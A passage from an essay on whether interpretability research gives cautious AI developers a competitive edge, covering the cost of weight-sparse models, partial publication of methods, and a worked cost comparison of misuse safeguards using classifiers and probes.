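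Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that ratio, the sparse equivalent of a model that costs $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion, and an answer that costs one cent to generate would cost $1 to $10. Graphics cards are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers, so the zeros scattered through a sparse model save them little work. Gao and colleagues think better software and training methods could reduce the difference, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match ordinary ones in efficiency.

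They also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models, which supports the approach as a research method. But nobody could sell a chatbot that costs 100 times as much to run as its rivals. Gao and colleagues instead propose building sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and then checking frontier models for the patterns they find. They also suggest training a sparse model to imitate a larger one on a single important subject, such as deception.

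### Who can use a published finding

OpenAI released the weights and code for these sparse models, and anyone can download Google DeepMind's tools for Gemma. In January 2025, Goodfire published autoencoders for two Llama models that had powered its commercial product. A developer can also benefit from outside researchers' findings about its model, as Moonshot AI can from Goodfire's account of Kimi.

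A company can keep some of the advantage by publishing only part of its method. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B with code for running the model but not for training it. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* expresses the essential operations in about 30 lines of code, which a rival could copy quickly. The rival would have more trouble obtaining the labelled training data and the practical lessons from a training run that used about 161,000 hours of graphics card time. Partial publication also means that outsiders can test the finished model but can't easily repeat the scaling study.

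Findings about architecture spread most easily, because engineers can use them without understanding the research. An engineer who adds an attention sink to a new model needs only the formula. Tracing a fault to its cause is harder to copy, because it requires access to the model's weights and people who can read activations, and few people can. The researchers also need to work closely with the team that trains the model. When Anthropic's researchers suspected that malformed examples had caused the replies in Russian, they could check the training data, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

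These barriers favour large developers, whether or not they are cautious. A small company that takes safety seriously but uses a model through another company's service can't read the activations. Specialist firms such as Goodfire could lower the barriers by selling their expertise. But if a firm sells the same tools to several developers, none of them gets a lasting lead from them.

### What the laboratories have gained

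Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have interpretability teams, and their published work is mostly about safety, including why models misbehave and how to monitor them for misuse. Google DeepMind describes its Gemma tools as a way to study jailbreaks, made-up facts and flattery.

None of the three has publicly said that interpretability raised a flagship model's benchmark scores or won the company customers. Companies sometimes keep useful methods secret, so their silence is weak evidence that they have gained nothing. But Dario Amodei has argued that interpretability could give a company a commercial advantage, and a clear example from Anthropic would help him make that case. The companies that do claim better models, Goodfire and Guide Labs, sell the technology.

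The known design improvements also spread quickly. Zeiler and Fergus described how they had improved on AlexNet, and OpenAI used learned attention sinks after other researchers had published the explanation for them. The rest of the industry could use both findings too.

The three companies with well-known interpretability teams are among the richest in the industry and can afford research that doesn't pay for itself. Anthropic's success therefore doesn't show that interpretability helps cautious developers compete.

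### A lead, cheaper safety or a gain for everyone

The same technical success can have very different effects on competition. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million a year on running their models, and only the cautious one pays for safeguards against misuse. Anthropic reports an extra cost of 23.7% for the first version of its classifiers and about 1% for the version with probes. Suppose also that someone later finds a way to cut all computing costs by a fifth.

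| Situation | Cautious developer | Rival without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the safeguards | $123.7 million | $100 million |
| Version with probes | $101 million | $100 million |
| Version with probes, and everyone uses the new finding | $80.8 million | $80 million |
| Version with probes, and only the cautious developer uses the finding | $80.8 million | $100 million |

The cheaper safeguards let the cautious developer almost catch up with its rival, but not overtake it. It keeps this benefit even if it publishes the method, because a rival that never paid for safeguards has no such costs to cut. Anthropic's experience supports this part of the example, although probes account for only part of its saving.

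When everyone uses the finding, both companies save money and their relative positions stay the same. Customers may pay less, but both companies can also afford to train larger models sooner, which is why some people worry about publishing such findings. The history of attention sinks and hybrid designs looks most like this case.

The cautious developer has a substantial lead only in the last row, and there is no public example of interpretability producing such a lead. It would last until a rival found the same method, hired someone who knew it or bought it from a supplier. A reckless developer could also discover the method first and keep it secret, in which case the reckless developer would have the lead.

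The rival might also adopt safeguards if they were cheaper. A company that refuses to add 23.7% to its running costs might accept 1%, especially if customers or regulators insist. The cautious developer would then lose any business it had won by being safer, but the public would have two safer models instead of one.
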